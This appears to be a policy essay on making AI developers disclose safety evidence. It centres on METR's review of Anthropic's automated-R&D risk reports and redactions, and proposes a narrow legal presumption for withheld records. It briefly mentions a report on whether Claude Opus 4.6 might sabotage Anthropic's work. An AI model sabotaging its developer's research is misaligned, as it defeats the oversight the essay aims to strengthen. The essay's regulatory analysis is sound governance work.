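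Developers also decide which evidence will exist. Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 10% chance of a bad result that would cost the developer 100 in lost sales. Running the test has an expected cost of 1 + 10 = 11, so skipping it is cheaper if there is no penalty. Delaying untested models would change this only if the delay cost the developer more than 11. A rule that penalises withheld results therefore has to penalise missing ones as well, at least for tests and logs that the developer knew in advance were required. The American trade courts treat poor record-keeping in this way. A developer can still run a required test badly, so a regulator needs its own staff to detect this.

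### Proposals to make developers prove safety

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose putting the whole burden on the developer. Under their rule of "unlawfulness by default", a high-risk system counts as unlawful until its developer demonstrates that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. They argue that lawsuits and fines come too late and that many injured people never get a remedy. Their rule would help the nurse with the five-year career break a good deal, because the developer would have had to show how its program treats such gaps before any clinic could use it.

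Wasil and colleagues make a similar argument about larger dangers in *Affirmative Safety* (2024). A developer would have to present a positive case that it keeps certain risks below a limit set by the regulator. They list evidence from the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and evidence about the company, such as its security and emergency plans. Their test is more workable than a demand for proof of safety, since the developer only has to show that a risk is acceptably low. But the regulator still has to choose the limit, and for some of these risks nobody can yet measure whether a model is under it.

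In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that the cost of training a given model falls too quickly for a government to keep everyone inside a licensing system, and that licences would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Falling training costs are a problem for any rule that aims to keep a capability out of everyone's hands, but less of a problem for one that aims to examine the most advanced models before anyone else catches up. The concern about concentration seems right, and here a presumption has an advantage over licensing, because it adds no costs for a small developer that answers the regulator's requests.

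A written safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards open. The burden of showing that the aircraft was safe was on the right party, but nobody on the other side read the safety case properly.

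Members of Congress have now taken up several of these ideas. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act, from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws and combine a duty of care with a power to block models.

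Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. His objection is strongest when the developer controls the evidence, because an agency needs detailed knowledge of the model to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and the developer can withhold that knowledge by staying silent.

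| Proposal | What it provides | Probable result if the developer withholds a test |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and standards, with a power to block | Depends on whether an untested model counts as failing the standard |
| FRONTIER Act | A power to block dangerous models, without binding standards | The government has to find other evidence |
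| Anthropic's draft | Action only against imminent, catastrophic risks | The government has to find other evidence, and a great deal of it |

A presumption would matter least under MONITOR and most under the last two. Its importance under SAFE is hardest to judge because government staff inside the company could run the test themselves, but most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

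### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A dispute in late 2026 over how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic illustrates these problems. If AI systems do most of the research, their successors could become much more capable before anyone has time to check them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report on this risk and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR (2026) objected, among other things, to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas a licensing authority could have sent the report back.

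In August, Anthropic's next risk report put AI's speed-up of research at less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. METR was allowed to read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

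The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number. The public version left out this uncertainty. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

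METR meanwhile carried out a longer study inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

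METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. In the published measurement behind the estimated speed-up, benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

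METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

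### What a reader can infer from the redactions

It would be a mistake to presume the worst of Anthropic, as Pratt did of the goldsmith. Anthropic showed METR the evidence. It also had a reason to redact the evidence whatever it contained, because data on how a leading company divides its computing power would help competitors. That reason is partly about safety, since helping competitors go faster would add to the danger METR was studying.

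Suppose a reader thinks the true factor is equally likely to be above or below two. If Anthropic would redact this much in 90% of cases where the factor is above two and 80% of cases where it is below, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and the redaction raises the probability that the factor is above two from 50% to 53%.

METR's judgement is better evidence of what the missing data show than the redactions themselves. Its published calculations would fit either a modest speed-up or a very large one. After seeing the missing data, most of the staff who worked on the study still estimated a speed-up of about two, so the data probably did not point strongly towards a small one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also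 warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

According to Mowshowitz, the redactions cover METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, so outsiders can't check its finding that it saw none. That finding bears on the future, which matters more than whether the factor last summer was 1.9 or 2.1. METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, so it has a reason to be gentle, although its reviews of the February and August reports were not flattering.

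Developers do not always redact this much. In March, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic shared that report unredacted (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference, since details of how to do research faster are worth more to a competitor than most findings about sabotage.

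Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report within a week or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

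Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He conceded the case against publication and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A judge does the same when she offers to let only one expert see the log. White's reason for refusing was that information could reach competitors, and a confidential copy largely addresses that concern. The committee could therefore infer more from a second refusal than from the first, though still not very much, because a company might also fear leaks from a committee of politicians or similar demands from other parliaments.

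The committee also has little to withhold from Anthropic if the company refuses. The committee does not license AI models, and the Commons can only weakly enforce its demands for papers. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company instead.

Readers of these reports currently have to assume that developers have not left out the worst, and a regulator should not have to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August report for revealing alarming things that Anthropic could have kept quiet, and took comfort from it "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

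### One possible rule

A regulator could use a much narrower presumption than unlawfulness by default. It would apply to one document or data set at a time, and only after the developer had refused a safe way to show it.

| Part of the rule | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Item requested | One identified record that the developer had to keep under a statute or its own safety framework, or that it has admitted having |
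| Deadline | 14 days, with one extension if the developer explains why it needs more time |
| Confidential viewing | A few vetted officials or experts read the item at the developer's offices, take no copies and publish only a description of it |
| Presumed fact | The single fact that the item would have tested |
| Rebuttal | The item itself, or other evidence that the presumed fact is probably false |
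| Consequence | The precautions that would follow if the fact were true, and no release until the developer produces or rebuts; a fine only if the regulator proves a breach |

If this rule had existed in August 2026 and a regulator had asked Anthropic for the private version of its risk report, Anthropic could have let the regulator's staff read it within days, because it had already shown that version to METR. No presumption would have arisen. The staff would have seen the sentence about exceeding a factor of two, so the regulator would have known about the company's doubts when it considered the early warning threshold. METR also had extensive other internal data, which the regulator would have had to request separately.

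If a developer refused to disclose the evidence, the regulator would presume that its models had crossed the threshold. The developer would then have to take the precautions its own framework requires at that threshold, such as tighter security or closer human supervision of AI research. These precautions would have to cover models that only its own staff use, because a ban on release would not affect unreleased AI systems that speed up research inside the company.

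The confidential viewing should come before the presumption, because it removes the best innocent reason for refusing to disclose evidence. It need not be very expensive. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks. Examining ten developers that thoroughly four times a year would take 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 full-time staff, and most requests would take less work because they would concern a single document.

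The consequence of withholding evidence is the hardest part to set. If the missing item shows a speed-up of 1.5, the developer will produce it and escape the precautions. If it shows 5, the developer may prefer to refuse, because the regulator will then presume only that the speed-up exceeds two. A fixed penalty would have the same weakness as the EU's presumption of defect, which a company can accept to avoid disclosing very damaging files. If the regulator instead keeps the hold in place until the item arrives, the developer loses more the longer it refuses. For a model already in use inside the company, the regulator would need to tighten the precautions every few weeks.

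A dishonest developer could hand over a falsified record, as Volkswagen's history suggests some would. The regulator would want to check records against the underlying logs occasionally and protect employees who report false ones. In the United States, the regulator would also need a statute, because the rule makes the developer disprove the presumed fact, and under *Greenwich Collieries* an agency seeking an order cannot impose that burden on its own. Without such a statute, the agency could still require the developer to respond with some evidence, but would then have to prove at the hearing that the threshold had been crossed.
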